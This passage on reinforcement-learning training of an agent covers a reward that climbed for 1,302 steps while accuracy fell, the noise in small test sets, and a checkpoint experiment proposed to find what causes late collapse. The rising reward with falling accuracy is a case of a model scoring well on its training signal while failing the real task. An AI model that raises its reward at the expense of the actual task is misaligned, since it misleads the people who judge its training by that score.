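Verma also describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, a gradual failure that did not show up in the training score. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent samples and 2.2 with 500. Noise in a small test can therefore look like a sudden collapse or a successful fix.

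### Testing what causes a late failure

A measure that changes before accuracy falls may cause the failure, or it may be an early effect of whatever causes it. The successful remedies only partly settle the question. For example, filtering out low-variance prompts would help if those prompts made the agent stop depending on its input, but it would also help if they only added noise to the updates.

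Checkpoints allow a more direct test. Developers could restart training from one checkpoint saved shortly before a known collapse and compare four continuations: no change, a stronger entropy bonus, a lower learning rate, and both changes together. All four would need the same turn limit and test questions, and each would need to be run with several random seeds, well past the point where the original run failed. If only the continuations with the stronger bonus avoided the collapse, that would be good evidence that the bonus prevented it.
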